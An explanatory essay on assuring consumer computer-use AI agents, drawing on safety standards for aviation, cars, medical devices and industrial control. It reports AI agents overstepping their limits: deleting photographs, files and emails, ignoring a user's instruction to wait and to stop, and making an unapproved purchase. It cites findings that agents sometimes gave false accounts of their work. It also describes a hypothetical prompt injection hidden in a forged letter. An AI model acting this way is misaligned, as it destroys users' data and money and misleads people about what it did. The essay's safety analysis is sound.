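# Assuring consumer AI agents that operate a computer: lessons from regulated software

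## What is a computer-use agent, and what does it mean to assure one?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a user's request by operating ordinary software through the screen, keyboard, files or commands. Asked to organise a folder, it opens the folder and moves the files, whereas a chatbot only gives advice. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a mistake in a conversation usually affects only the text, while the same mistake in live software can delete a file or leak a secret.

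Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence others can examine, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. Aviation, medicine, car making and industrial control have established ways of producing such evidence for software. Consumer agents are newer, and in one way they are harder to assure than a flight computer, because the owner of a home computer can install an agent, swap parts of it and widen its permissions at any time without an engineer's approval.

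Suppose a parent has a folder called Family, with years of photographs from several phones, scanned passports and birth certificates, tax returns, school letters, and a few hundred files with names like scan0042.pdf. Some of these files exist nowhere else. The parent asks an agent to "Tidy up this folder" and goes to make dinner. The request is vague, as ordinary requests often are. Tidying could mean sorting, renaming or deleting duplicates, and the parent probably hasn't decided which. The parent would insist that nothing irreplaceable disappear, but people don't usually bother to type that.

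Companies already advertise almost exactly this job. MacRumors' *Google Gemini Spark Comes to Mac With Local File Automation* (2026) gives the example of Google's agent sorting PDFs from a Downloads folder into labelled subfolders, and HotHardware's *Perplexity's Personal Computer AI Agent Is Now Available to All Mac Users* also mentions sorting a cluttered downloads folder. By 20 November 2026, Google's Gemini could also take control of a Mac (Collins, 2026, *Google Gemini can now take control of your Mac*). OpenAI offers computer use in ChatGPT Work and Codex, and added its newest models there on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Cowork can open apps and fill in spreadsheets on a Mac. People install the open-source agent OpenClaw themselves, and Microsoft is building an agent called Scout on its technology.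 Access can be limited. Google launched Spark for macOS as a beta for adult subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, starting in the United States (*Gemini Spark updates*).

### The loop

All of these products work by repeating a short cycle. Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* lists the model's inputs in each round as the user's request, a screenshot and a history of recent actions. 9to5Google's *‘Gemini 2.5 Computer Use’ model enters preview with strong web, Android performance* describes the remaining steps. The model returns a function call, which is a line of structured text representing one action, such as a click, and client-side code executes it. The code then captures the new state of the screen, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete.

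In the first round for the Family folder, a program might take a screenshot of the open file window and send it to the model with the parent's request. The model returns an instruction to double-click at a certain point. The program moves the pointer there and double-clicks, a subfolder opens, and the program takes another screenshot. This program is part of the harness, the ordinary software around the model that feeds it observations, executes its actions and applies permissions. Long jobs take many rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task on XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 desktop and web tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours.

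Agents differ in what they observe. A screenshot works with nearly any program, but the model has to read small text and locate small targets from pixels. Web pages and many applications also expose their structure as a tree of labelled elements, such as a button with its name and state, and Chen and colleagues note that these trees let an agent find and control elements precisely. Some agents avoid the screen when they can. The Decoder's *Anthropic lets Claude take control of your desktop* describes Claude first trying its connections to apps such as Slack or a calendar, and controlling the desktop directly only as a fallback.

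They also differ in how they act. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a research harness tested on the same benchmark, has one component that clicks, types, drags and presses hotkeys, and another that runs shell commands. These are typed instructions that control a computer without using its windows and icons. A single shell command can move four hundred photographs, which would take many drags with a mouse.

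Chen and colleagues write the agent as a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step t, it chooses an action a based on its internal state h (roughly, what it has retained so far), the latest observation o, the goal g and the constraints c. In the example, g is "Tidy up this folder", and c is mostly unwritten. The observation is also partial, since a file window might show only thirty of two thousand file names and none of the files' contents. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model and also makes explicit that the computer's response to an action is partly random. For example, a window may open late or not at all.

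### Why the same click can be harmless or irreversible

A model might return an instruction to click the centre of the screen, where a dialog box has an OK button. The click is harmless if the box is a notice that a folder has been created, but it permanently deletes 212 items if the box is a request to confirm their deletion. A harness that inspects only the action can't distinguish these cases, because the instruction is the same in both and the harm depends on what the click confirms.

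Timing makes this worse because the model works from a screenshot that is already slightly old, and a box can appear between the screenshot and the click. Programmers call this a time-of-check/time-of-use failure, in which a condition changes after the program checks it but before the program acts on it.

Shell commands are easier to read in a log, but each one can change more. They also lack some of the safeguards that desktop software provides. A photograph dragged to the Bin can be recovered for a while, but the standard Unix delete command bypasses the Bin. Moving files is less obviously dangerous but perhaps more likely to cause trouble here. If two phones have each produced a picture called IMG_0001.jpg, a file manager normally asks before replacing one with the other. The standard Unix move command usually doesn't ask by default, so one of the photographs is lost without warning.

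Whether an action can be undone depends a good deal on the surroundings, including which program carried it out, whether a backup exists, and whether a cloud service has already copied the deletion to the family's other devices. This makes it harder for a system to recognise which actions need the user's approval. Google's *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes an optional safeguard for businesses that requires explicit confirmation for sensitive or irreversible actions, so some part of the system has to identify them. Google's desktop app avoids this problem, according to its page, by having the user approve every action with one tap. However, a parent who is busy cooking may not read the fortieth request as carefully as the first.

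### Who is responsible for which part

Several parties shape what a computer-use agent does, although the user sees a single product. The model developer trains the model and, when it runs remotely, operates it. The harness maker decides what the model sees and which of its proposed actions go ahead. The operating-system vendor determines what permissions exist and what deletion does, and application vendors design the buttons and warnings the agent encounters. Add-on developers supply connectors to other services. The user installs the agent, grants it access, phrases the request and answers its questions.

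One company can fill several of these roles, and the combination can change. OpenAI makes both the GPT-6 models and the Codex harness. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the flagship model it released in September 2026, also quotes another company, Cognition, about putting that model into Cognition's own harness. According to HotHardware, Perplexity's Mac agent works with more than 400 connectors and lets a subscriber switch with one click between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity itself. If that agent loses a photograph, the cause could be a misread screenshot, a badly written connector, a missing confirmation or the parent's vague instruction.

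The division also matters for measurement. OpenAI ran an internal safety test on computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, where a lower score is better. Its older model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% in the basic set-up and 4.3% with Auto-review, a protection outside the model that can refuse an action. Adding Auto-review made less difference to GPT-6 Astra, which scored 2.4% without it and 1.8% with it. These figures come from the company's own test, so they deserve some caution, but a fivefold change with the same model makes it hard to describe a model as safe on its own. Safety claims should instead be about the configuration, the exact combination of model, harness, add-ons, permissions and operating system that is running.

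### Four arrangements

Computer-use agents have four common arrangements, which differ in where the parts run and who can change them. Some products don't fit neatly into one arrangement, so the table shows the typical case for each.

| Arrangement | Who controls updates | Who controls permissions | Who holds the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in a vendor's remote browser | The vendor, for everything | The vendor limits what the browser can do; the user chooses what to upload and which accounts to open | The vendor; the user sees what the vendor displays |
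| Vendor's app on the user's machine, remote model | The vendor for the model, and usually for the app | The user grants access from options that the app and operating system provide | Mostly the vendor, perhaps with a history on the machine |
| Open-source harness, remote model | The user for harness and add-ons; the model developer for the model | The user | The user for actions on the machine; the model developer for requests it receives and keeps |
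| Everything local | The user | The user | The user, if logging is on |

Perplexity's agent has moved between two of these. It first ran on the company's servers, and the Mac app then gave it access to the user's own files, with work split between the servers and the Mac. This greatly increases the risk to the Family folder, because an agent confined to a remote machine can damage only the copies that the parent uploads, while an app on the Mac works on the originals. A vendor can still limit which files the agent can reach. MacRumors reports that Gemini Spark users link particular folders and can revoke access at any time.

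OpenClaw can belong to either of the bottom two rows, depending on whether its owner connects it to a company's model over the internet or to one on the same machine. *The world's biggest tech companies are betting big on computers* (Eadicicco, 2026), a CNN report, describes developers who keep it running on a dedicated home computer and check its progress by text message. It also covers RTX Spark, a chip Nvidia announced in June 2026 that is intended to let Windows laptops run agents without connecting to the cloud. Laptops with the chip were due that autumn, and analysts expected them to be expensive, so fully local agents may remain uncommon for a while.

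Running an agent locally does not guarantee that the user controls it. A laptop maker could ship an agent whose model runs entirely on the laptop's own chip, then replace that model overnight and give the owner no way to refuse. A hobbyist who rents a server abroad, installs an open-source harness on it and picks every setting has much more control, even though the agent runs remotely. A third party may also hold the controls. OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra off for enterprise customers until their administrators enabled it, so an employee may have no say over the agent on their own computer.

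Assurance is hardest for user-controlled local deployment, an installation on the user's own machine where the user chooses the model, permissions, add-ons and updates. An open-source harness that calls a remote model fits this definition, except that the developer of the chosen model decides when that model changes or becomes unavailable.

### What there is to assure

"Is it safe?" runs together several properties that an engineer would want to test separately.

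Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues define reliability as the probability that an agent succeeds on every one of several runs of the same task. They measure it with pass^k, where k is the number of runs. If an agent tidied the folder correctly 95% of the time, and the monthly runs were independent, its chance of going a year without a failure would be only 0.95¹², or about 54%.

Safety concerns harm, whatever the cause. An agent that stops at the first ambiguous file and asks for help may be safe even if it is useless for tidying. An agent can also behave consistently and still be unsafe, for example by deleting every cropped or retouched photograph as a "duplicate", month after month. Safety engineers look for hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm, such as a delete command aimed at the wrong folder. A hazard may cause no harm, because the parent presses cancel or has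 a backup, but a designer can detect and block it before the photographs are deleted.

Security means protection against deliberate interference. A central security problem for agents is prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text in a page, message or file that it should treat only as material to read. For example, one of the school letters could be a forgery, with an instruction in white type for any AI system that opens it to email the passport scans to an outside address. The parent would not see the instruction, but the model would receive it in the same stream as the parent's request. Chen and colleagues describe software environments as "mixed-trust by default" for this reason. An agent that is very good at sorting genuine files could still obey the forged letter.

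These properties mean little without an operating envelope, which is the set of tasks, software, permissions, users and conditions that a claim about the agent covers. In the example, the envelope might be sorting PDFs and photographs within one linked folder on a Mac, with a current backup, no shell access and no ability to send anything out. If the parent then links a folder shared with relatives, anything established for the original envelope no longer applies as it stands.

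Published capability figures measure something different from any of this. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. That is a partial score, the average share of credit earned per task, so it doesn't mean that the agent completed 72.6% of the tasks. It also covers only the offline part of the benchmark's August release, which is 82 of the 108 tasks according to *RSIAgent* (2026), a study that used that release. The benchmark's primary measure is binary completion, which credits a task only when every checkpoint passes. Epoch AI, a research institute, charts that measure on its results page, *OSWorld 2.0*. Partial scores can be much higher than completion rates. When XLANG Lab introduced the benchmark, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of the tasks.

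Tasks in the benchmark have about 27 checkpoints each. If the Family folder task had 27 of equal weight, an agent that failed only the check that every original photograph still exists would get a partial score of 96% and a binary score of zero. An agent whose only mistake was misspelling a subfolder's name would get the same scores. XLANG Lab audits safety-sensitive behaviour in separate reports, which seems right because the completion score doesn't distinguish between these failures. OpenAI says it ran its tests in a research environment or through its API, where results may differ slightly from those of the ChatGPT that customers use.

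A claim that someone could assure would be narrower and easier to check: with this version of the model and harness, inside this envelope, every original file still exists after the agent runs. Evidence would include records of what the agent did across many runs, in a form that a person outside the company could inspect. The vendor holds most of those records if the parent uses a vendor's app. If everything runs locally, they are on the parent's own machine, provided the parent turned logging on.

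## What do regulated industries require of software before it is trusted?

Before the 1980s, heavy industry used electromechanical relays to shut down dangerous processes. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university text on industrial safety systems, recounts the objections many safety specialists raised when programmable controllers arrived. They argued that software was harder to inspect than wiring, that its faults could stay hidden until unusual conditions triggered them, and that people could change it too easily. Companies and standards bodies responded by agreeing on how to build and check such software, and in 1998 they published the result as IEC 61508. Aviation had started earlier, with the first version of DO-178 in 1982. Medical devices and cars later got their own standards, IEC 62304 and ISO 26262.

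### From possible harm to required evidence

All four standards fit the same sequence. The developer writes down the intended use, meaning what the system does, for whom and under what conditions. Safety engineers then look for hazards and ask how badly each one could hurt somebody. The severity of that harm sets an integrity level, which determines how rigorous development and evidence must be. The hazards also determine the software's requirements, and the developer must show that the finished software meets them.

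The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, explains why the development process matters. Engineers used to find design errors by testing a system exhaustively. This still works for simple equipment, but nobody can list every state of a complex system, and even if somebody could, there might be too many to test. The FAA therefore accepts "development assurance", a planned and systematic effort to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. A flight control system needs a great deal of this assurance, while a passenger entertainment system needs little more than evidence that it can't interfere with anything important.

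Engineers commonly use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to find out what could go wrong. They list each foreseeable failure of each component and work upwards to its effect on the whole system. For the Family folder, one entry might be an out-of-date screenshot, with an unintended deletion as its worst effect. Another might be that the backup program stopped working in March and displayed no warning. The FAA calls this a latent failure, and it is harmless until the agent overwrites a photograph. Aircraft designers must eliminate significant latent failures where practical, and otherwise shorten the time they can go unnoticed.

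Fault tree analysis starts from a bad outcome, such as losing the only copy of a photograph, and works backward to the combinations of events that would produce it. In this example, the smallest combination is an overwritten file and a failed backup.

Neither method is easy to apply to very complicated parts. The FAA accepts that an exhaustive part-by-part FMEA is not feasible for modern microcircuits, so engineers instead analyse what each unit does. They can make up for the lost detail by assuming that every failure of the unit leads to the outcome they fear. An analyst would have to treat a language model in a similar way, because nobody can predict the effect of an error in one of its billions of parameters. The cautious assumption is that the model might at any time propose any action that the harness can execute.

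### Industrial control: IEC 61508

IEC 61508 grades individual safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. The four grades, called safety integrity levels, run from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and the numerical failure target for each level depends on how often the function has to act.

A low-demand function acts less than once a year on average, so it is measured by the probability that it fails when needed. Lundteigen gives the bands as 0.01 to 0.1 for SIL 1, 0.001 to 0.01 for SIL 2, 0.0001 to 0.001 for SIL 3, and 0.00001 to 0.0001 for SIL 4. A valve with a failure probability of 0.005 is in the SIL 2 band and may fail once in 200 demands. If the pressure rises dangerously once a year, the valve reduces the expected accident rate to one in 200 years.

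Other functions act at least once a year, or run continuously as part of normal operation. They are rated by dangerous failures per hour. The range is 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for SIL 1 and falls by a factor of ten at each level, to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4. A check that stops an agent from overwriting photographs would be in this group, since it might run four hundred times in one evening. Even at SIL 1, it could have no more than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous operation.

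The numbers suit hardware that wears out at a measurable rate, but they don't cover systematic faults such as programming mistakes, which cause a failure every time the same conditions recur. Installing a second copy of the program doesn't help, because it contains the same mistake. A SIL therefore also determines how much redundancy the hardware needs, which software methods are acceptable, and how strict the procedures must be. Lundteigen notes that some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate a function to that level, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

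### Aircraft: DO-178C and one in a billion

Aviation regulators grade the failure of an aircraft function by its worst effect. The FAA allows minor failures, such as those that slightly increase the crew's workload, up to about once in 1,000 flight hours. Major failures may occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, hazardous ones once in 10 million, and catastrophic ones, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, once in a billion.

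The last figure comes from rough arithmetic for Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Proving this by analysing every hazard together was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, one in a billion per hour.

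The FAA still uses the figure, with several restrictions. It applies to a failure condition of the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, and only to hazards that engineers can treat statistically. It does not predict the accident rate, and a calculation that meets it is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. A separate and arguably more important rule is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Designers must assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is.

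DO-178C, the current version of the software standard, applies once this analysis has identified what the software must do and how much harm its failure could cause. Its levels run from A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, for software with no effect on safety. The developer must meet a set of objectives, such as showing that the software requirements are accurate and consistent. Rapita Systems, which sells software verification tools, counts 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E.

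Rapita also lists a failure rate beside each level, but these rates are targets for the aircraft. Under DO-178C, developing software to Level A does not give it a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ or any other rate, and safety analysts may not use the level in their calculations as they would a pump's measured failure rate.

*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructs the reasoning that DO-178C leaves implicit. At Level D, the developer refines the aircraft system's requirements into high-level software requirements. The developer then tests the compiled program against those requirements, including with abnormal inputs, and checks that it is compatible with the aircraft's computer. Level C adds detailed low-level requirements and a check of the software's architecture. Evidence on planning, version control and quality assurance gives reviewers reason to trust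 the results.

Developers also measure structural coverage, or how much of the code the tests exercise. As Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains, they first run tests based on the requirements and then look for code that those tests never reached. Unreached code may mean that a test is missing or that the program does something the requirements don't call for. Level C requires the tests to execute every statement, and Level B requires each decision to come out both true and false.

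Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can independently change the result. In an example from LDRA, another tool vendor, a decision with six conditions has 64 possible combinations but needs only seven well-chosen tests. Compilers sometimes add or rearrange code, so at Level A the developer must also account for differences between the source code and the program that runs.

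DO-178C requires independence for some objectives, which Ansys explains as verification by someone who did not produce the item. Rapita counts 33 such objectives at Level A, 21 at B, 8 at C and 5 at D, although other published tallies are slightly lower. An open-source harness with one volunteer maintainer could not meet any of these objectives without outside help.

### Cars and medical devices

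ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles and grades a hazard by three factors. Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that a person may not survive. Exposure measures how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would matter, on a scale from E1 to E4, where E4 means more than about 10% of operating time. Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

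The standard combines these three ratings in a table that is equivalent to adding them. A total of ten gives the highest automotive safety integrity level, ASIL D. Nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. Below seven, ordinary quality management is enough. If a steering column could lock at speed, a developer would probably rate the fault S3, E4 and C3, for a total of ten. A similar fault that most drivers could manage might be rated C2, which would lower the level to ASIL C. Higher levels call for stronger design and testing methods, including MC/DC at ASIL D. The standard also sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D, but sets none for software.

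IEC 62304, a standard for medical device software, bases its requirements on how severely a software failure could injure someone. Under its 2015 amendment, software is Class C if its failure could lead to death or serious injury, and Class B if the worst result is a lesser injury. It is Class A if it can't contribute to a hazardous situation, or if measures outside the software keep the risk acceptable. Manufacturers must assume that the software will fail, so they can't justify a lower class by claiming that failures are rare. They can count protection outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on how fast a pump can deliver a drug. Class B requires a documented architecture, and Class C adds a detailed design for each unit of software.

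| Standard | Field | What sets the grade | Grades, lowest to highest | Numerical failure target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Industrial control; also a basis for standards in other fields | The risk reduction that a safety function must provide | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | For each safety function; design mistakes need separate controls |
| DO-178C | Airborne software | The worst effect of a software failure on the aircraft | Levels E, D, C, B, A | None for software; the aircraft function has one |
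| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Severity, exposure and controllability | Quality management, then ASIL A, B, C, D | For random hardware failures only |
| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | Possible injury, after counting outside protections | Classes A, B, C | None |

Level A is the strictest grade for aircraft software but the least strict for software in cars or medical devices, so a supplier's claim to have "Level A software" is ambiguous unless the supplier names the standard.

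### One requirement, from hazard to test

Traceability would probably seem the strangest practice to people who make consumer apps. Each safety requirement must be linked to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and each piece of code must be linked to a requirement.

The hazard is that the harness carries out a move that overwrites one photograph with another of the same name. The system requirement might be that no original file is lost during a run. From this, an engineer derives the high-level requirement that the harness must refuse to move a file to a location that already has a file with that name.

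Code that checks whether the name is free and then moves the file would be open to a time-of-check/time-of-use failure if, for example, a cloud service added a new IMG_0001.jpg between the two steps. The low-level requirement should therefore specify a single operation that moves the file only if the name is free, which both macOS and Linux provide. If the operation fails, the harness must leave both photographs alone and report the conflict to the model.

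The tests come from the requirements. One puts two different pictures called IMG_0001.jpg in separate subfolders and tells the harness to combine the subfolders. Another creates the conflicting file at the last moment. A third uses names that differ only in capital letters, which a Mac normally treats as the same name. The harness might also allow a move only if three conditions hold: the source is in the linked folder, the destination is in the linked folder, and a current backup exists. These conditions have eight combinations, but four tests satisfy MC/DC. In the first test, all three conditions are true. Each of the other three tests makes a different condition false and checks that the harness refuses the move.

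A reviewer can follow this chain in either direction, but it covers only moves that go through the harness's function. If the agent also has a shell, it can use the ordinary move command and bypass this code. The tests would still pass with complete coverage. The fault would be in the system requirements, which should have prohibited or restricted shell access. Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process to get such requirements right. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group for Britain's nuclear safety advisers, concluded that errors in requirements generally have the most serious impact.

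### Parts that the maker did not write

Most products include code their maker didn't write. IEC 62304 uses the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for software that others developed for general use, or that lacks adequate records of its development. A manufacturer may use SOUP in a medical device but must identify its name, maker and exact version. For Classes B and C, the manufacturer must also specify what the component has to do and what it needs to run, and check the component's published list of known faults for any that could create a hazard. A new version requires a fresh assessment.

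A harness maker that followed these rules would treat a remote model and every connector as SOUP. It could struggle to identify the model's exact version if the developer updates the model without changing its name. It would also find it difficult to list the model's known faults. Conventional software has bugs that someone can describe and reproduce, whereas a model might misread one scanned letter in a thousand for no reason that anyone can identify.

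Software can also qualify through past use. Lundteigen notes that most industry-specific standards assume that products have either an IEC 61508 certificate or documented evidence of proven use. The evidence has to concern the same version in similar conditions. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 calls for about 1.2 billion hours of service without an incident that could have endangered anyone. If a million people each used an agent for an hour a month, collecting those hours would take a century, and the vendor would have replaced the model long before then. Littlewood and colleagues explain that the evidence doesn't simply transfer to the new version, because software is discontinuous and the effects of a small change are much harder to predict than in a mechanical system.

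Developers also depend on tools. A faulty compiler can insert an error into a correct program, and a faulty test tool can miss one. Under DO-178C and its companion DO-330, a developer must qualify a tool if it replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody checks its output. Qualification is most demanding for tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software. If a coding model wrote part of an aircraft program, the developer could either qualify the model or verify everything it wrote, and verifying the output is surely easier at present.

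### Does a rigorous process show that software rarely fails?

Most of this evidence concerns what developers did. It is weaker evidence that the software rarely fails than one might expect from the size of the standards.

In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway report on a 2014 workshop about whether software safety standards work. They found little compelling evidence either way. No requirement in DO-178C directly measures the software's contribution to safety, or even its correctness. Developers show that people reviewed the requirements and that tests covered the code, and everyone else infers from this that the software is correct and safe. Holloway and Graydon found the same gap when they reconstructed the standard's argument. Neither DO-178C nor its supporting documents explained why meeting the Level D objectives for requirements was enough, so they could only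 state that it was.

Littlewood and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the standards of the 1990s, finding that conformance alone could not confirm that software was fit for its purpose. They also found that the reliability anyone could demonstrate for software was quite modest. (Testing has statistical limits, which are severe for rare failures.)

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that no recorded commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. That record is impressive if correct, but it depends on what counts as a failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did broadly what its specification required, but the specification was dangerous, and a standard concerned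 mainly with whether software meets its specification could not be expected to reveal that.

Graydon and Holloway have other reasons to doubt the argument from history. The companies that follow the standards may also be the most careful, and several people at the workshop thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without any standard. Very rare failures might not show up in the hours flown so far. A standard that worked for older aircraft could work less well for software with more autonomy.

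Three arguments support software standards better than the accident record does. First, each required activity acts as a filter, so testing may catch a mistake that the requirements review missed. Second, organisations learn good habits by following the standards, and those that can't meet them are kept out. Third, inspectors can use the standards to insist on changes, which may be worth a lot even if the text is imperfect. All three arguments seem plausible, but none provides a failure rate.

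I would not dismiss process evidence on these grounds, because a developer who can't say which version passed the tests has no usable test results.

The paperwork for Level A aircraft software is valuable partly because the aircraft's design must survive any single failure and inspectors can refuse approval. A consumer harness that copied only the paperwork would get much less from it.

### Machine learning

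Engineers can't trace a requirement for a trained model's behaviour to specific lines of code. In conventional software, they can point to the line that refuses to overwrite a file. A model's ability to recognise that a retouched photograph is not a duplicate comes from training and is spread across its parameters. Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise, doesn't help either, because a neural network runs largely the same arithmetic on every input. A few prompts could exercise nearly all of its code and reveal almost nothing about how it will behave on the next prompt.

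*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, describes a gap between the methods used to build AI and those that conventional safety standards recommend. It concludes that developers will need alternative safety arguments to fill this gap.

Levy and Perl describe work in which a solver proved particular safety properties of small neural networks, of about 300 neurons each, for a version of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. The method becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. They propose that a regulator should instead set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs, and that statistical sampling should then estimate whether a system stays within that probability. Their method deliberately excludes malicious attacks, so it would not cover the forged school letter with hidden instructions.

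Standards bodies have moved more slowly than the technology. In aviation, the European standards organisation EUROCAE has been working with SAE International on a process standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. The European regulator EASA published guidance in 2024 for systems that assist people or work alongside them. The guidance adds "learning assurance", which covers how developers select data, train a model and verify the result. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation. This work has concentrated on models that stop learning before they enter service. That is a sensible place to start, but these models are very different from a general-purpose agent that reads whatever is on the screen.

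For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262 with guidance on training data, safety requirements for an AI component, and the argument that the component meets them. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is provisional, and ISO must later confirm, revise or withdraw it.

Industrial control has been the most cautious. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which Lundteigen's text of July 2026 still uses, lists AI-based fault correction as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, is more permissive. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that could be covered with additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. Because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements that a product could be certified against.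 The committees responsible have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

TR 5469's demands also depend on how a system uses AI. They are highest where AI makes decisions within a safety function, and lowest where enough separation prevents it from affecting safety. A large language model would be very hard to place in the first of the three technology classes. The harness's block on overwriting files is ordinary code, though, so its developer could specify, trace and test it by methods the older standards already accept.

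## How much harm can an agent do on a personal computer, and could that set an integrity level?

The older standards grade software by the harm it could do. Grading a consumer agent the same way requires knowing what agents can destroy on an ordinary computer, and users have already reported many examples.

### Five cases

In February 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist in the San Francisco Bay Area, asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. According to The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, which is based on his post on X, the agent requested permission to delete temporary Office files and he agreed. It then deleted a folder with fifteen years of family photographs. In a screenshot quoted in Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, the agent explained that its script had run "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and its contents without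 asking for confirmation, on a folder it had treated as empty. iCloud had already synchronised the changes, and his wife had no Time Machine backup. Apple eventually pointed Davidov to an iCloud feature that keeps removed files for 30 days, and tens of thousands of files were loading when he posted.

In the same month, Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so (her posts are reproduced in Willison, 2026). The request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness shortens a long conversation to make room for more, and her instruction was lost. She messaged the agent several times from her phone to stop, but it kept removing emails until she ran to the computer. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and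 colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at more than 200 emails.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* covers an August 2026 Reddit post by a user who had asked the agent for a backup. The agent was apparently using a Unix-style shell on Windows, which writes C:\Users as /c/Users. It mistook the user's profile directory for a misplaced backup and deleted it. The user wrote that the agent had wiped the "entire drive", but the command in the article covers only the profile folder.

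A month later, another developer asked Claude Code to repair some software by working on copies and leaving the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, an old test copy contained 614 junctions (Windows folders that redirect to another location) that led to the live files. When the agent cleaned up the test copy, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the history stored in Git, a version-control program, so Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore their contents.

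The oldest case, from February 2025, also cost the user the least. Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. In his column, which the NZ Herald republished, he describes signing in to grocery services that held his saved credit cards and walking away from the computer. The agent bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and a tip and fees brought the total to $31.43, as recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes training the agent to hand control to the user when a task needs payment details. Because a saved card leaves no details to enter, this safeguard may never have been triggered. OpenAI also required the agent to get confirmation before any purchase, and the company admitted to Fowler that this second safeguard had failed.

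| Case | Permission in force | What the user got back | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family photographs, Claude Cowork | Access to the desktop; approval to delete temporary Office files | iCloud restore under way | User's account alone, with a screenshot |
| Emails, OpenClaw | Power to delete mail; a typed instruction to wait | Not stated | User's account alone, with a screenshot |
| Profile directory, Claude Opus 5 | Shell commands, including deletion; approval setting not stated | Not stated | User's account alone |
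| 48,218 live files, Claude Code | Power to delete files; a typed instruction to leave originals alone | Nothing reported | User's account alone, in a post since deleted |
| Eggs, Operator | Signed-in accounts with saved cards; confirmation required before purchases | No refund reported | User's account, and OpenAI confirmed the error |

### Causes without rates

None of this shows how often agents do such things, because nobody counts the times an agent sorts a folder without a problem. People post about disasters, and journalists choose the most striking posts.

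The stories can also be wrong. In *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, Tom's Hardware blamed an agent for the loss of a finished season, but Wang and colleagues found that the broadcaster's investigation attributed the loss to human error. They checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source available for each. They confirmed 168 as recorded, corrected 76, found that the sources contradicted two, and could not confirm seven. Even a confirmed record can be weak evidence, because the most detailed source is sometimes the victim's own post.

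An agent's explanation of what went wrong isn't very reliable either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps. The Cowork explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the household seems to have checked it against the computer's records.

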